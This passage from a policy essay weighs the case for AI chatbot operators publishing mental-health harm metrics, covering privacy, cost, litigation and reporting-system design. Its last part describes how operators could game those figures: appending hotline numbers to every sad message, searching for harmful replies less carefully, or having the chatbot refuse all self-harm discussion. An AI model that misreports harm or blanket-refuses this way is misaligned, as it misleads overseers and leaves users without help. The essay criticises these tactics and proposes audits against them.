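Conversations about suicide or mental illness are among the most private data a company holds. Removing names may not be enough to protect users, because Rao and colleagues cite work showing that timestamps and activity details could still identify them. Monthly totals would reveal very little about any individual, so privacy is a much weaker objection to publishing rates than to releasing conversations. Approved researchers could read the conversations on the company's own systems under confidentiality rules, though some users would reasonably object even to that.

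Monitoring also costs money, and frequent alerts take up staff time. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act cites a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". This argument is not very persuasive for the largest developers. OpenAI, for example, already grades samples of its production traffic and would mainly have to publish the results. A small company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model may have neither the data nor the staff to do this. A reporting duty that applied only above a certain number of users would exempt it, but would miss small products with unusually vulnerable users.

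Companies also fear that whatever they disclose will be used against them in a lawsuit. Being candid can put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning became an entry in the AI Incident Database, while a competitor that never looked for such users would have had nothing to disclose. Requiring the same figures from every large company would remove much of that disadvantage.

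Wei and Heim explain that a reporting system rarely both helps an industry learn and holds companies accountable, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary, such as a voluntary one like the FAA's for learning and another through which the public can prompt audits. Confidential reports help engineers but don't inform the public. A regulator could publish industry totals without naming anyone, but readers couldn't tell from them whether a particular company's fix worked.

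Finally, companies have an incentive to manipulate any figure that affects their reputation. A chatbot operator could raise its number of crisis referrals by including a hotline number in the reply to every sad message. It could also lower its count of harmful replies by looking for them less carefully, or by making the chatbot refuse to discuss self-harm at all.

Publishing several measures together would make it harder for a company to improve one number without reducing harm. A company that refused more requests would have to show its refusal rate, and one that gave out hotlines indiscriminately would have to show how many of those users needed one. Auditors could also run realistic test conversations through a product and see how many the company's monitoring caught. If it caught 80% one year and 40% the next, reported harm could halve even though actual harm had stayed the same.
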